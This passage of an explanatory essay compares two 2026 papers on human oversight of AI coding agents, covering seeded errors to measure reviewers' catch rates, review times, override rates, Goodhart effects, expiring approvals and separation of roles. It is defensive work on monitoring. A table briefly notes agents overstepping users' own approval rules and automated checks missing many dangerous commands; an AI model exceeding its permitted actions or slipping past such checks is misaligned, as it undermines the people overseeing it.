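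*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends the same for agents, using what it calls "canaries", and suggests that a person who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. Each role needs its own kind of test. The company can test its automated checker with thousands of dangerous commands on a copy of the system. It can give the billing reviewer code with a wrong refund total, and break a copy of the login page to time the on-call engineer's response. The company must keep the planted code from reaching customers even if the reviewer approves it.

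A reviewer's catch rate is hard to estimate from a few seeded errors. A reviewer who catches 8 of 10 could have a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%. Catching 40 of 50 narrows the range to between 66% and 90%. But if a reviewer sees ten changes a week and one in twenty contains a seeded error, collecting 50 results takes about two years, and the agent will have changed by then. If all ten engineers review at that pace, the company can get a useful figure for the team in ten weeks.

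Seeding also raises the catch rate it is meant to measure, because people find more errors when errors are common. If one real change in 1,000 is harmful and the company plants an error in one of every 100, errors become about eleven times as common. The catch rate in a special test week will therefore be higher than in an ordinary week. Seeding all year avoids this. The company can plant only mistakes it has thought of, which is a harder problem, because experiments with planted search targets suggest that the targets mainly help people find more of the same kind.

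**Review time** is easy to record. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests looking for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or that don't get longer when the work gets more complex. Very short times reveal reviews that can't have been thorough, since nobody can read 300 lines of code in four seconds. A long review is weak evidence of careful checking, because the reviewer may have taken a break or may have looked without noticing the errors. In the circuit board experiment, people who trusted the robot searched for about as long as the others but missed more defects.

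The **override rate** is how often the monitor rejects or changes the agent's proposed actions. A fall could mean that the monitor has stopped looking or that the agent has improved. Planting errors for the monitor to catch can help tell these apart, because an improvement in the agent shouldn't make the monitor miss more of them. The paper also proposes recording whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, which seems a promising sign of attention but is new and untested.

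All of these measures are also ways of watching employees. The paper acknowledges that employers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that the measures are subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become misleading once people aim for it. Reviewers would refuse harmless changes if their bonuses depended on the override rate, and would learn to recognise seeded errors if their bonuses depended on catching them.

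The company could tell each reviewer privately what they missed and give managers only the team's figures. Reviewers would still get the individual feedback that helped people in Cymek's experiment with pairs, and only the team's figures are precise enough to act on. But managers might not learn that one reviewer approves everything. That risk may be too great for a drug database, but it is probably worth accepting for most software.

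Test results go out of date. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent with a memory can change from week to week without any announced update. Where evidence is lacking, they recommend setting conditions under which an approval expires and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The company might decide that its results lapse after three months, or sooner if it changes the model, gives the agent new permissions or has a serious incident. The agent then loses access to production until somebody repeats the tests.

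### Two lists of remedies

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and *Keeping an Eye on AI*, both from 2026, aim to make oversight work, but they are useful at different stages. The first mostly catalogues remedies. The second provides a framework for working out what an organisation's oversight consists of and where it might fail.

| Measure | *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* | *Keeping an Eye on AI* | Tested on AI agents? |
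|---|---|---|---|
| Making people think before they approve | Record your own view first; answer a question about your assumptions | Clear guidelines for when to intervene | No known test |
| Limits on the agent | Rules for what it may do without approval | Guardrails set before deployment, where real-time oversight may be infeasible | Yes, for users' own rules: people mostly chose "ask", then approved most oversteps |
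| Automated checks | Machine checks alongside human review | Warning systems for overseers | Yes: miss rates from about 6% to 81% |
| Better displays | Interfaces that direct attention; related actions grouped for review | Information that people can find, notice and interpret | Partly: a dashboard raised output but not the sense of control |
| Measuring the overseer | Seeded errors, review times, override rates, audits | Calls for ways to evaluate oversight | Seeded errors only, as a measurement |
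| Keeping skills | Regular work without AI; training | Training and long-term investment in expertise | No known test |
| Breaks and rotation | Breaks, shifts and changes of task | Enough time and resources for oversight | No known test |
| Separate roles | The overseer shouldn't benefit from approval | Assign roles explicitly; one person may hold several | No known test |

Older experiments with other kinds of automation give some support for taking breaks and returning to manual work, so there is reason to try them. But there is no known test of either with people supervising coding agents, so nobody knows how large the benefit would be.

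*Keeping an Eye on AI* tests its template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Filling it in for the hiring case revealed that two official overseers might each leave the work to the other. It is useful to find such a problem before anyone gets hurt, but the template's designers filled it in themselves, and none of the four cases involved a coding agent.

The framework also ranks taking over from a failed system as the least demanding form of effective oversight, below detecting errors and below working together to get better results than the person or the AI could alone. The takeover research gives reason to doubt that order. For example, an engineer called at 3 a.m. to repair a database she has never seen has a harder job than a colleague who only has to notice that logins are failing.

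The papers disagree most clearly about whether one person should hold several roles. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls for an overseer who gains nothing from approval. *Keeping an Eye on AI* allows a radiologist to both use and oversee a diagnostic system, and in its air traffic example, oversight is part of the controller's ordinary work. The controller already has to understand the traffic to do the job, so overseeing the AI adds relatively little to it. The engineer, however, was writing a payment feature, which taught her nothing about the database. Combining roles is therefore most defensible when doing one gives the person the knowledge needed for the other.

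*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that breaks, rotation, separate roles, seeded errors and audits still work when an overseer's judgement gets worse, because they don't depend on that judgement in the moment. This is a good reason for the company to introduce them before adding more questions to its approval prompts, since a tired engineer can click through new questions as easily as the old ones. The argument is least convincing for separate roles, because a reviewer with no stake in the result gets tired too.
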